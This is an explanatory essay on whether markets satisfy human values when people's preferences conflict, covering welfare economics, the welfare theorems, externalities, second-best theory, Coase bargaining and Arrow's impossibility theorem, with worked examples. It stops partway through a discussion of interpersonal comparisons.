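# Do markets serve human values when people's preferences conflict?

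## What it means to ask whether a market serves people's values

A market is an institution in which people and organisations exchange goods and services, usually for money, so that prices form. People take part in markets when they buy bread, rent a flat or take a job. Many separate decisions to buy, sell or walk away determine how much bread a city eats and who lives beside the park, without anyone deciding the overall result. Philosophers and economists have argued since at least the eighteenth century about whether such results are good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013). The argument is hardest when people want incompatible things, because no outcome can give everyone what they want. Anyone who calls the outcome good then needs some view of how the conflict should be resolved.

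Most of the vocabulary comes from welfare economics, which judges economic outcomes by their effect on people's welfare, and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's votes or preferences into one collective decision.

### Preferences, values and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason for it. Two commuters who prefer the bus to the car have the same preference, even if one hates parking and the other worries about the climate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a preference a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a particular person and compares one thing with another. "Maria prefers tea to coffee" describes a preference in this sense, but "Maria likes tea" does not, because it doesn't compare tea with anything.

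A value is what a person judges good or right on reflection, and it may differ from what the person chooses or buys. Someone who thinks factory farming is wrong may still buy cheap factory-farmed chicken. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a paper about what artificial intelligence should aim at, argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value and an imperfect stand-in for it. Preferences also depend on what a person currently understands about the options, as *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) points out. A father may switch cereals after reading the label because he values his children's health, which he also valued when he bought the old cereal.

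Economists usually assume that a person's preferences form a complete and transitive ranking. Complete means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if Maria prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. The usual defence of transitivity is that people without it are easy to exploit. Suppose Maria would pay a penny each time to swap coffee for tea, tea for water, and water for coffee. After three swaps she has the coffee she started with and is three pennies poorer. Real people do not always fit the model. Experimenters have found intransitive choices, and plenty of people could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

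Utility is a number assigned to an option. Early neoclassical economists such as William Stanley Jevons, writing in 1871, assumed that people maximise their own happiness, and used utility to mean an amount of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure such amounts accurately, and in the twentieth century economists largely stopped treating utility as happiness and used it only to rank options. This ordinal utility "contains no information beyond the ranking", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003). If Maria prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1.

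We can learn more about Maria's preferences from her choices between gambles. If she is indifferent between coffee for sure and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of tea and a 20 per cent chance of water, coffee lies 80 per cent of the way from water to tea on her scale. Such numbers are called cardinal. As with temperature, differences between them are meaningful, but the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary.

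Maria's scale still applies only to her. If tea scores 10 on her scale and 5 on Tom's, that doesn't show that she would enjoy it more than he would. Showing that would require an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from something than another loses. Parents make such judgements when they give the spare blanket to the colder child. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) reports that most welfare economists think it makes no sense to ask whether one person's preferences are better satisfied than another's. Many of their methods are designed to work without such comparisons.

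### The terms for judging an outcome

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. A commuter caught in the rain might pay up to £8 for an umbrella. Another commuter may want the umbrella just as much but have only £3 to spend, so willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as desire.

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and trades at which everyone buys what they most want within their budget and supply equals demand. At a street market, for example, strawberries would sell at a price that empties the stalls just as the last willing buyer leaves. "Competitive" means there are many buyers and sellers, their goods are comparable, and both sides have the same information, so no single trader can move the price. Real markets only approximate these conditions.

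An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Two children reach such an outcome if they swap lunch items until no further swap would please them both. "Better off" here means only that a person gets something they prefer, so the test needs no comparison between people. Competitive equilibria are Pareto efficient under strict conditions, which is one reason economists treat them as an ideal. But the test is a low bar in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which people care only about how much food they get and always want more. A distribution in which millions starve but no food is wasted is then Pareto efficient, while one in which nobody starves but some food is wasted is not.

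An externality is an effect of a trade or an act of consumption on someone who is not party to it, such as the noise from a neighbour's new drum kit. A public good is something that everyone in a group gets if anyone does. For example, a street lamp lights the pavement for a household that refused to pay for it as well as for those that paid, and one person's use of the light doesn't reduce what is available to others.

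Aggregation means combining many people's preferences into a single ranking, choice or score. A social welfare function is a rule that does this for a whole society, ranking outcomes based on its members' preferences or welfare. Families use rough versions of such rules to choose holidays. One family might pick the trip with the greatest total enjoyment, which is the utilitarian rule. Another might judge each trip by how much the person who likes it least would enjoy it, and pick the trip that scores highest. This rule is called maximin and is associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

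The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that each rule needs a different kind of comparison between people. To add up enjoyment, the first family must compare gains and losses, which means judging whether the daughter gains more from the beach than the son loses by missing the mountains. The second family must compare levels, which means judging which of the two would be worse off. Neither family can apply its rule using rankings alone, and a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits what any other rule could do with rankings.

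Pareto efficiency avoids comparing one person's gains with another's losses. But used as the only test, it can't rank two outcomes when some people prefer one and others prefer the other. If a change would delight 99 people and mildly annoy one, the test does not rank it above leaving things as they are.

### Four kinds of conflict

Preferences can clash in several ways, and markets deal with them differently.

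The simplest conflict is over something scarce, as when two families want the same flat and only one can live there. In a market, the flat goes to the family willing to pay more, and the other keeps its money and looks elsewhere. Neither has to persuade the other that it deserves the flat, or even know that the other exists. The market can settle the conflict this way because the families do not need to end up with the same thing.

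Markets sometimes serve people's values when their preferences conflict, but they can fail to when people share a good. Residents along a river may disagree about whether they would rather have clean water and more expensive paper from the mill upstream, or dirty water and cheap paper. They all share one river, so nobody can buy a clean one for themselves. Clean water is a public good, and the pollution is an externality of selling paper. Any resident who paid towards a clean-up would bear the full cost of their contribution but get only a small share of the benefit. The river can therefore stay dirty even if every resident would gladly pay a fair share to clean it. If residents rank the options differently, some will have to live with a river they did not want.

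A third conflict arises because people care how others live. A vegetarian may want her neighbours to give up meat, a churchgoer may want the shops shut on Sundays, and a donor may want strangers to have enough to eat. These are external preferences, which concern other people's lives or what other people receive rather than one's own consumption. In a market, the vegetarian can boycott the butcher or give money to a campaign, but her neighbour can still buy meat without her approval. Whether that is a defect depends on the preference, since some external preferences are generous and some are malicious. Philosophers who define welfare by preferences usually want to filter out the malicious ones before counting, which they call laundering.

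Finally, people may want the same thing and disagree about the facts. Two parents by the river both want healthy children, but one believes the mill's discharge is harmless and the other believes it is poisonous. Evidence could end their quarrel, as it could not end a quarrel between people who simply want different rivers. Combining opinions can help here too. In 1785 the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet showed that if each member of a jury judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. (If members are more likely to be wrong than right, a bigger jury makes things worse.)

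Markets also pool what people know, since prices move with information that no single person holds. Prices reflect people's mistakes too, as in 2006, when house prices in the United States were badly inflated. Economists value exchange because it leaves both parties better off "in expected terms" (*Markets and Economic Theory*, Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Social Sciences, 2013), but expectations can be wrong.

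Much of the dispute about markets comes from treating these different conflicts as one. Meat involves several of them. Farmers who want the same field for cattle or for wheat are competing for a scarce resource, while emissions from livestock affect a climate that everyone shares. A vegetarian's objection to her neighbour's dinner is an external preference, and whether red meat is bad for the heart is a question of fact. The fact that supermarkets stock both steak and lentils is good evidence that the market serves different tastes in food, but it does not address the harm to the climate. Nor does that harm show that the market does a poor job of getting people the dinners they want.

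### Three readings of "aligned"

The term "aligned" with human values comes from research on artificial intelligence, where it means roughly that a system does what people want or what is good for them. Some researchers now apply it to institutions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) says that people want markets "to coordinate human needs and resources" and argues that preference satisfaction is too thin a model of what people value. An outcome is aligned if it matches what the people affected want or value, under a stated rule for settling their conflicts. Without such a rule, the word has no definite meaning when people disagree.

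Even for one person, "aligned" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes the preferences a person's behaviour reveals from those the person would have if rational and informed, and distinguishes both from what is good for the person or morally right. For markets, three readings matter most.

On the narrowest reading, an outcome is aligned if it satisfies people's preferences, so a smoker who wants cigarettes and can buy them at a price he accepts is well served. A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers comes about, whether or not it pleases them. This reading appeals to economists partly because they can observe choices and partly because it spares them from telling other people what is good for them.

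On a more demanding reading, the question is whether people's lives go well, and by that standard the cigarettes may be a failure. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that satisfying people's preferences does not always improve their welfare, because people do not always prefer things for their own benefit and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Some identify it with happiness, some with material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, and some with satisfying the preferences a person would have after calm and fully informed thought. Economists can avoid this dispute by treating preferences only as evidence of welfare. Some preferences are better evidence than others. People choosing a new car mostly think about their own needs and know what they are buying,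 which is often untrue of their views on environmental protection.

On the third reading, the question is whether the outcome is morally right. Suppose a poor voter sells his vote to a rich one. Both prefer the deal, and the money may well improve the seller's life. Critics still object that citizens who trade votes can no longer relate to each other with equal respect. On this reading, equality, freedom and justice matter in their own right. Most economists would not deny that these values matter, but they concentrate on welfare because their tools suit it and because they hope to keep the other questions separate.

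### The main positions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts thinkers about markets into friends, foes and "critical friends". Views on conflicting preferences divide more finely, and some people hold several at once.

- Many economists hold that competitive markets, under the right conditions, satisfy preferences so fully that any further gain to one person would cost another.
- Some social choice theorists hold that conflicting rankings yield no single neutral objective for a market, or anything else, to serve.
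- Friedrich Hayek and others in the Austrian school of economics hold that a market needs no common objective, because it lets people with different aims cooperate under shared rules.
- Defenders of natural property rights, such as Robert Nozick, hold that people's right to trade what they own justifies markets independently of how the results score.
- Egalitarian critics hold that a market counts people in proportion to their money, so that the wishes of the rich weigh more than those of the poor.
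- Elizabeth Anderson, Michael Sandel and other philosophers hold that buying and selling is the wrong way to value certain goods.
- Critics of revealed preference hold that purchases are poor evidence of what people want for their society.
- Marxists hold that markets divide and alienate people, and hope for another way of organising economic life.
- John Stuart Mill, John Maynard Keynes and Rawls, among the critical friends, hold that markets are useful instruments whose purpose and limits politics should set.

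## The case that markets satisfy preferences efficiently

Economists who argue that markets serve people's preferences usually have two theorems in mind. The first is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The second is that any Pareto efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if what people own is first redistributed in the right way. Gérard Debreu (1983) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, that he and Kenneth Arrow worked out the modern versions separately in the summer of 1950. In *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (1954, republished in 2013), Debreu called the ideas they proved "old beliefs in economics."

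Both theorems need assumptions, and Arrow's *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969) sets out the important ones. The first theorem needs what Arrow called the universality of markets, meaning that a person's utility depends only on what that person buys and that everything that matters to people has a market. It also assumes that markets are competitive, that everyone knows all the prices, and that charging a price uses no resources.

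The second theorem also needs convexity. For a consumer, this means that the average of two baskets of goods is never worse than both. Someone who would happily live in London or Edinburgh, but would hate to split each week between them, breaks this rule. For firms, convexity rules out large savings from producing on a bigger scale, as in a railway network. Arrow added that departures from convexity matter only when they are large relative to the whole economy.

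### Proving the first theorem

The proof is short. Take an economy in which people swap goods they already own and nobody produces anything. Person *i* starts with a bundle *eᵢ* and ends, at equilibrium prices *p*, with a bundle *xᵢ*. A bundle *x* costs *p·x* at those prices. Assume that everyone would always like more of every good, so all prices are positive. Suppose a different allocation gives *yᵢ* to each person, and that everyone likes it at least as well as the equilibrium and at least one person likes it better.

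1. Anyone who likes the new bundle better could not have afforded it, or they would have bought it. So for that person *p·yᵢ* > *p·eᵢ*.
2. For everyone else, *p·yᵢ* ≥ *p·eᵢ*. If the new bundle cost less than the person's budget, they could have bought it, spent the change on a little more of something, and ended up with a bundle they liked better than *xᵢ*. But *xᵢ* was already the best they could afford.
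3. Adding these up over everyone, the proposed bundles cost more in total than all the goods in the economy are worth.
4. The proposal can only hand out goods that exist, and those goods cannot cost more than they are worth. So the proposal is impossible.

No step compares one person's gain with another's loss.

### Apples and loaves

In an example of what the theorem guarantees, Maria and Tom each have utility ln(apples) + ln(loaves), so each extra apple or loaf adds less utility than the one before. Both therefore spend half their budget on apples and half on loaves.

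Suppose Maria owns 10 apples and Tom owns 10 loaves. The goods are equally plentiful and the two have the same tastes, so the market clears when one apple trades for one loaf. Each has a budget worth 10 and ends up with 5 apples and 5 loaves, for a utility of about 3.2. Both are much better off than before trading, when each had none of one good and therefore a utility of minus infinity, because utility here is logarithmic.

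Now suppose Maria owns 9 apples and 9 loaves while Tom owns 1 of each. The price is the same, but both already hold what they would choose to buy, so nobody trades. Maria's utility is about 4.4 and Tom's is 0. This outcome is efficient too. Maria would need one and an eighth loaves to give up an apple without being worse off, and Tom has only one.

Every division that gives Maria as many apples as loaves is efficient, however much or little she gets. Some inefficient divisions are also better for Tom than the efficient one he has. If he had 1 apple and 9 loaves and Maria had 9 apples and 1 loaf, both could gain by trading, so the division would be inefficient, yet Tom's utility would be about 2.2 instead of 0.

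Efficiency, then, removes waste and does not settle conflicts over who gets what. Whatever gave Maria nine-tenths of the food had settled that conflict before the market opened. As Arrow wrote, the price system determines the distribution of income "only in the sense of preserving the status quo". (One can also describe the result as the best choice for a planner who counts Maria's utility nine times as heavily as Tom's.)

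The second theorem implies that a government could achieve an equal division by taking 8 apples from Maria, giving them to Tom, and letting the two trade. Maria would start with 1 apple and 9 loaves, Tom would start with 9 apples and 1 loaf, and they would trade without further help until each had 5 apples and 5 loaves. Stiglitz (1991) explained in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* that this matters so much to defenders of markets because, if the theorem applies, nobody can object to capitalism for leaving too much wealth in too few hands. The government could redistribute first and leave the rest to trade, so economists could study efficiency and leave fairness to politics.

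But the transfer has to be a lump sum, meaning its size can't depend on anything the person can change. If the government takes 8 apples because Maria grew 9, she may plant fewer trees next year. A tax on her talent for growing apples would avoid this, but officials can't see talent, and she has a reason to hide it. Stiglitz concluded that equity and efficiency are not as separable as the theorem suggests. Arrow pointed out that the theorem gives people no reason to accept a market's outcome unless they already accept the distribution it starts from.

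### Prices and scattered knowledge

A mathematician who knew what Maria and Tom owned and liked could have calculated the 5 and 5 division without a market. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek objected that no single mind ever has the facts needed for such a calculation. They exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flats are free this week. Much of this knowledge goes out of date quickly, and much of it is lost when officials turn it into statistics, because they have to lump together things that differ in location or quality.

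Hayek's best-known example is tin. If a mine fails or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and people who use it start to economise. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those, and their users adjust in turn. Hardly any of these people need to know why tin became scarcer, or even that it did. Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications" in which a producer watches a few dials and adjusts.

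Consumers also have knowledge that a planner lacks. Maria knows whether she would rather have another loaf than another apple. A planner would have to ask her, trust her answer and ask again next week, while in a shop she just buys the one she wants. This is the best reason to think that markets satisfy differing tastes well, and it does not depend on the theorems. Hayek accepted that market adjustments are probably never perfect, but he claimed that people acting on prices will use more of what they collectively know than a central board could.

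How efficiently markets satisfy preferences depends on what prices leave out. *The Epistemic Seduction of Markets*, an essay in The Raven by a philosopher who first trained in economics, describes the search for a dentist after a bicycle accident. The author compared prices and reviews for hours and still could not tell which clinic was competent. Shoppers avoid this problem with yogurt partly because inspectors have already checked the dairies. The essay also describes a day at university when a class on respecting consumers' preferences came just before one on how companies change them. The author also notes that cheap air fares leave out the flight's damage to the climate.

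This doesn't refute Hayek's tin example, in which buyers know what they are getting and need only decide how much to use, but it does narrow his argument. Prices convey scarcity well, but they are a poor guide to quality that buyers cannot judge, and they leave out costs that neither buyer nor seller has to pay.

### When markets are missing

Those unpaid costs are externalities, and they break the first step of the proof, which assumes that if Tom prefers the proposed allocation, he prefers his own bundle in it. But if Maria's factory fills his kitchen with smoke, he may prefer an allocation in which he has the same goods and she makes less smoke. He couldn't buy that allocation at any price, because nobody was selling it.

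Arrow showed that the theorem still holds in theory if each effect on another person counts as a separate commodity with its own price. The smoke reaching Tom would then be one good and the smoke reaching his neighbour another. With a thousand people and one original good, there would be a million commodities.

Real markets for them face two obstacles. The first is exclusion, since a seller of clean air would have to be able to supply Tom without supplying the house next door. The second, which Arrow thought economists had neglected, is that each of these markets has exactly one buyer and one seller, so there is no competition to set a price. He gave the example of a lighthouse with only one ship in range at a time. The keeper could easily exclude a ship that hadn't paid by turning off the lamp when it came near, but the keeper and the captain would still have to haggle over the price.

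Other markets are missing too. A young welder cannot buy full insurance against her trade becoming obsolete, or order most of what she will need in thirty years at a price fixed today. Arrow concluded that some markets are missing in any world where time matters.

He also raised a harder problem and left it unresolved. Suppose a man spends money campaigning for a law against something his neighbours do in private. His spending suggests that their behaviour affects his utility. If economists count that effect as an externality, then markets are inefficient nearly everywhere, because people nearly everywhere disapprove of one another. If they follow John Stuart Mill and don't count it, they are making a moral judgement about whose preferences matter. This choice does not arise under the first theorem, but only because the theorem assumes that people have no such preferences.

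### Imperfect information

*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) undermined the hope that these failures are exceptions that economists can correct one at a time, with measures such as a pollution tax or a public lighthouse. Greenwald and Stiglitz asked whether a government could introduce a small tax, compensate everyone so that nobody was worse off, and still have money left over. If so, the original equilibrium was not efficient.

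In an ideal market, a small tax can't make everyone better off, because when it changes prices, sellers gain only what buyers lose. These gains and losses no longer cancel out when people's decisions also change something that others care about and that has no price. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that imperfect information routinely creates such effects. For example, employers who can't tell good workers from bad know only the average quality of the pool they hire from. Each worker who joins the pool shifts that average slightly for every employer, and because no one pays for the shift, it works like an externality. In their model, any small tax that raises average quality leaves a surplus that could make everyone better off.

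The alcohol example shows why a small tax does buyers almost no harm. Insured drivers do not bear the full cost of their accidents, so they take too little care. The last drink a person buys is worth barely more to them than its price, so they lose almost nothing if a tiny tax deters them from buying it, while the reduction in accidents is a real gain. As the tax rises, it deters drinks that people value more, and the government should stop raising it when the added loss to drinkers equals the added benefit from fewer accidents.

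Information is imperfect and some markets are missing in "for practical purposes, all economies", so Greenwald and Stiglitz concluded that real markets are rarely efficient, even by a standard that allows for what governments cannot know. They showed in a model that a helpful tax almost always exists, but not that officials could find it or that the gain would be large.

### Second best

When real markets fall short of the ideal in several ways at once, fixing only some of the flaws can make things worse. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956, and their result is known as the theory of second best. It is easiest to see when two flaws offset each other.

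Suppose the paper mill on the river is a monopoly. Paper costs £400 a tonne to make, and each tonne does £800 of damage downstream. The mill maximises its profit by selling only 8 tonnes at £1,200 each, which also happens to limit the pollution. If the government brings in competitors, the price falls to £400 and sales double to 16 tonnes. Assuming demand rises steadily as the price falls, buyers gain £9,600. But the mill loses £6,400 in profit and the people downstream suffer another £6,400 of damage, so the losses exceed the gains by £3,200.

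The theory is a problem for anyone who argues that making one market more competitive must be an improvement because perfect competition is efficient. It is equally a problem for reformers who want to correct one failure in isolation. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) drew the lesson that the effect of any one policy varies with its context. He was replying to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who had defended piecemeal fixes as the best policy under quite general conditions. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a more hostile assessment, dismisses the whole approach as "filling imaginary economic boxes". This complaint has some merit, since the mill example works only because someone supplied the figures. Without them, the theory can't be used to decide what to do about the mill, though it still shows that the usual advice might be wrong.

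### Bargaining, and comparing real institutions

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase offered a different reply to the problem of externalities. He pointed out that the people involved can often make a deal. Take a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's wheat. Suppose one more steer is worth £50 to the rancher and would trample £80 worth of wheat. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will not keep the steer. If it doesn't, the farmer can offer him £65 to get rid of it, which leaves both better off. When bargaining costs nothing, the rancher gives up the steer under either rule. The law still decides who pays, so here too efficiency does not resolve the conflict over distribution.

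Coase stressed that bargaining is usually costly, and a rancher and a farmer can bargain more easily than a mill and ten thousand households. People also hide what a deal is worth to them, so free bargaining may fail when the parties don't know enough about each other, as Joseph Farrell argued in 1987. Arrow described developers who need every plot on a site. Each owner can hold out for the entire profit, so the project may stall for years.

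He doubted that bargaining would always work even if it were free. For example, suppose three people can each produce 1 unit alone, any two can produce 4 together, and all three can produce 5. They waste the least by all working together. But any pair that gets less than 4 between them would do better to leave, and giving every pair at least 4 takes at least 6 units, so however they divide the 5, some pair would do better to leave. Some theorists reply that rational people would foresee this and split the output equally, and Arrow thought the question unsettled.

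In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz accused other economists, including Arrow, of a "nirvana approach", in which they compared real markets with an ideal and, when the markets fell short, concluded that the government should step in. He argued that they should compare real markets with real governments, which have poor information and interests of their own. This is a fair challenge to Greenwald and Stiglitz, who acknowledged in a footnote that they had ignored the political process that would produce their taxes.

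Arrow largely agreed. By 1969 he was writing that the losses from a flawed market must be weighed against those from whatever would replace it. In one of his examples, an insurance company that can't tell healthy customers from sick ones charges everyone a blended price, so the healthy buy too little cover. The government could make insurance compulsory, but this wouldn't account for some people minding risk more than others. Neither arrangement is efficient, and Arrow did not think it obvious which was better.

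Demsetz's standard can also count in favour of markets, and history offers some rough comparisons. The essay in The Raven draws on its author's memories of growing up in Bavaria near the Czechoslovak border, and of how few shops and how little fresh paint there were on the other side when the border opened. The essay gives markets only part of the credit for the difference, since the West also had strong unions and publicly funded schools and research. Stiglitz, who regarded mass unemployment as the most telling evidence against the efficient-market picture, still conceded that the record of the alternatives had "hardly made these alternatives inviting".

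But comparing real institutions means deciding whose gains matter more, which Pareto efficiency was supposed to avoid. Compulsory insurance, for example, would suit some people, while the open market would suit others. Voting may not settle the matter because, as Arrow noted, a majority can prefer option A to B, B to C, and C to A.

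## The case that conflicting preferences yield no single neutral objective

Suppose a town owns an empty plot and three residents must decide what to do with it. Maria ranks a park first, then housing, then a farm. Tom ranks housing first, then the farm, then the park. Priya ranks the farm first, then the park, then housing. Maria and Priya prefer the park to housing, and Maria and Tom prefer housing to the farm. The park should then beat the farm, but Tom and Priya prefer the farm. Whichever option the town picks, two of the three residents prefer another.

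If the residents vote on two options and then put the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so the result depends on who sets the agenda. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and they can matter even if they are uncommon. If each resident were equally likely to hold any of the six possible strict rankings, a cycle would appear in 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in 18.

The case against a neutral objective rests on a proof that the problem extends well beyond majority voting, to other rules that might replace it.

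### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow was still a graduate student when he took up the problem. Earlier writers had studied voting rules one at a time. Arrow instead listed conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on a rule that turns people's rankings into a ranking for society:

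- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings people happen to have. With three people, three options and ties allowed, there are 2,197 combinations to cover.
- Social ordering: the answer is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever everyone else wants.
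- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two. If nobody changes their mind about the park and housing, society's ranking of the park and housing stays the same, whatever people come to think of the farm.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails on social ordering, as the plot shows. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a person's ranking, always produces an ordering but fails on independence. Suppose three of five residents rank housing, park, farm, and the other two rank park, housing, farm. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, housing wins by 13 points to the park's 12. If the two park supporters now move housing below the farm, housing drops to 11 and the park wins, although nobody has changed their mind about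 which of the two is better. Park supporters could also do this dishonestly. Jean-Charles de Borda is supposed to have replied that he meant his scheme for honest people. (Developers who train AI models on people's comparisons can end up with a version of the same rule.)

### How the proof works

The standard proof relies on the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive for the park over housing if society ranks the park higher whenever everyone in the group does, whatever others think. Le Breton and Weymark (2002) outline the proof's three steps in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*.

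1. A decisive group's power spreads. Suppose society ranks the park above housing when everyone in some group prefers the park and everyone else prefers housing. Now let the group rank park, housing, farm. Let everyone else put housing first, with the park and the farm in either order. Society ranks the park above housing by assumption, and housing above the farm because everyone does, so it ranks the park above the farm. Nobody outside the group had to prefer the park to the farm, and by independence no other preferences bear on that pair. The group is therefore decisive for the park over the farm. Similar arguments make it decisive for every pair.
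2. A decisive group shrinks. Split a decisive group of two or more people into two parts. Give one part Maria's ranking, the other part Tom's, and everyone outside the group Priya's. Both parts prefer housing to the farm, so society does too. If society ranks the park above the farm, it sides with Maria's part against everyone else, and by step 1 Maria's part is decisive on its own. If it doesn't, the farm is at least level with the park. Housing is above the farm, so housing is above the park. Only Tom's part prefers housing to the park, so Tom's part is decisive.
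3. By weak Pareto, the whole society is a decisive group. Splitting it again and again leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

Step 2 uses the same three rankings as the quarrel over the plot. Any rule that meets the other conditions can avoid the cycle only by letting one person break it.

Critics reject independence more often than any other condition. Arrow argued that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options, but independence also excludes preferences about available ones. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gave the example of the 2000 American presidential election, in which Ralph Nader was on the same ballot as Al Gore and George W. Bush. To decide whether voters as a group preferred Gore to Bush, the rule must ignore where they placed Nader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as surprising how little anyone has written to justify the condition.

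Others would relax the requirement that society rank its options consistently. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was asking society for a kind of consistency that belongs to individuals. Arrow later answered that without transitivity, the result depends on the order in which options are compared, as it does when someone sets the agenda for the plot. A compromise is to require transitivity for strict preferences but not for ties. Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they agree and can each veto any change.

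If the oligarchy includes everyone, the rule is in effect the Pareto test from welfare economics, with a tie wherever people disagree. Economists who judge markets only by Pareto efficiency have therefore taken one of the exits from Arrow's theorem. (Even weak Pareto has critics, since Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it can clash with a person's right to decide private matters.)

### Does the theorem apply to markets?

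Arrow's proof assumes that people might rank the options in any order, but shoppers' preferences are more predictable. If Maria cares only about her own groceries, she will not prefer one apple and one loaf to two of each, and she is indifferent between any two outcomes that give her the same basket. Arrow noted that if everyone is like this, a rule only has to work for preferences of this type.

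Majority voting can fail to produce a winner even when people care only about their own shares. Suppose Maria, Tom and Priya vote on how to divide 12 loaves, with their shares listed in that order. Tom and Priya prefer 0, 8 and 4 to 8, 4 and 0. Maria and Priya prefer 4, 0 and 8 to 0, 8 and 4. Maria and Tom prefer 8, 4 and 0 to 4, 0 and 8. Each division therefore loses to another by majority vote.

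Predictable preferences help when the options lie along a single line. Suppose the residents have agreed on housing and disagree only about how many homes to build. Maria wants 10, Priya 30 and Tom 60, and each likes a number less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, with the middle person's favourite at the top. Here that is 30 homes. Some research suggests that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to this pattern. But markets deal in thousands of goods, and Le Breton and Weymark, who surveyed research on Arrow's conditions in economic settings, concluded that some version of the impossibility typically returns once there is more than one dimension.

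Arrow's impossibility result holds even when shoppers are selfish, because their tastes still vary enough. Consider a basket of 5 apples and 1 loaf, a basket of 2 of each, and a basket of 1 apple and 5 loaves. No basket contains more of everything than another, and a reasonable person could rank them in any order. Theorists apply Arrow's argument to trios of outcomes like these, then link overlapping trios to show that the same person dictates the ranking in all of them.

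If everyone always receives something, no rule for ranking allocations of two or more goods satisfies independence, weak Pareto and nondictatorship. A rule can satisfy all three if some allocations leave a person with nothing at all, but this exception is unattractive. In Kim Border's 1983 example, one person's preferences determine every comparison between allocations in which both people have something, and the other person can prevail only in comparisons where somebody has nothing. The impossibility also holds for dividing a fixed stock of goods, provided everyone gets some of each, and for assigning four or more people one room each. With a fixed stock, the conditions can become compatible if everyone is certain to have identical tastes, but then people no longer disagree about what is worth having.

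These results are about ranking all possible outcomes, whereas a market produces just one. Le Breton and Weymark found that rules for choosing an outcome fare better than rules for ranking them. Instead of producing a transitive ranking, a rule for choosing must keep the same choice when some of the other outcomes become unavailable. This requirement never applies in an economy where people only exchange goods and throw nothing away. No way of dividing 10 apples is also a way of dividing 9, so changing the amount of goods never leaves a smaller set of the same outcomes. Rules that satisfy the other conditions are then easy to find.

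A market can be part of such a rule. If everyone starts with an equal share of the goods and trades to a competitive equilibrium, the result is efficient under the usual assumptions, and nobody dictates it. This is the best reply a defender of markets can make to Arrow, but it concedes a lot.

A rule that identifies only the best outcome can't be used to compare two flawed ones, which is what an official must do when deciding whether to break up a polluting monopoly. Someone also has to choose the equal starting shares, and nothing in Arrow's conditions favours them over a nine-to-one split.

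### Comparing one person with another

Preference rankings leave out facts that most people would want to know. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and someone proposes moving money from Peter to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. If their fortunes were swapped, Paul would still want Peter's money and Peter would still want to keep it. A rule based only on the pattern of preferences must treat the two proposals alike. The economist Paul Samuelson remarked of a similar case that one "need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

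In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework to include numbers for how much each person gains or loses, and found that the numbers alone do not avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Suppose residents' choices between gambles reveal how strongly each of them feels about the plot, on the scales in this table.

| | Park | Housing | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Tom | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Priya | 9 | 4 | 10 |
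| Sum | 20 | 13 | 17 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Product | 90 | 80 | 120 |

When everyone's scores are added, the park has the highest total. But the size of a unit on Tom's scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all his scores by ten represents the same preferences, yet gives housing the highest total. A rule whose result doesn't depend on the choice of units therefore can't use the total, and Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds for such rules. The impossibility goes away only if scores are also comparable between people, so that a point for Tom means as much as a point for Maria.

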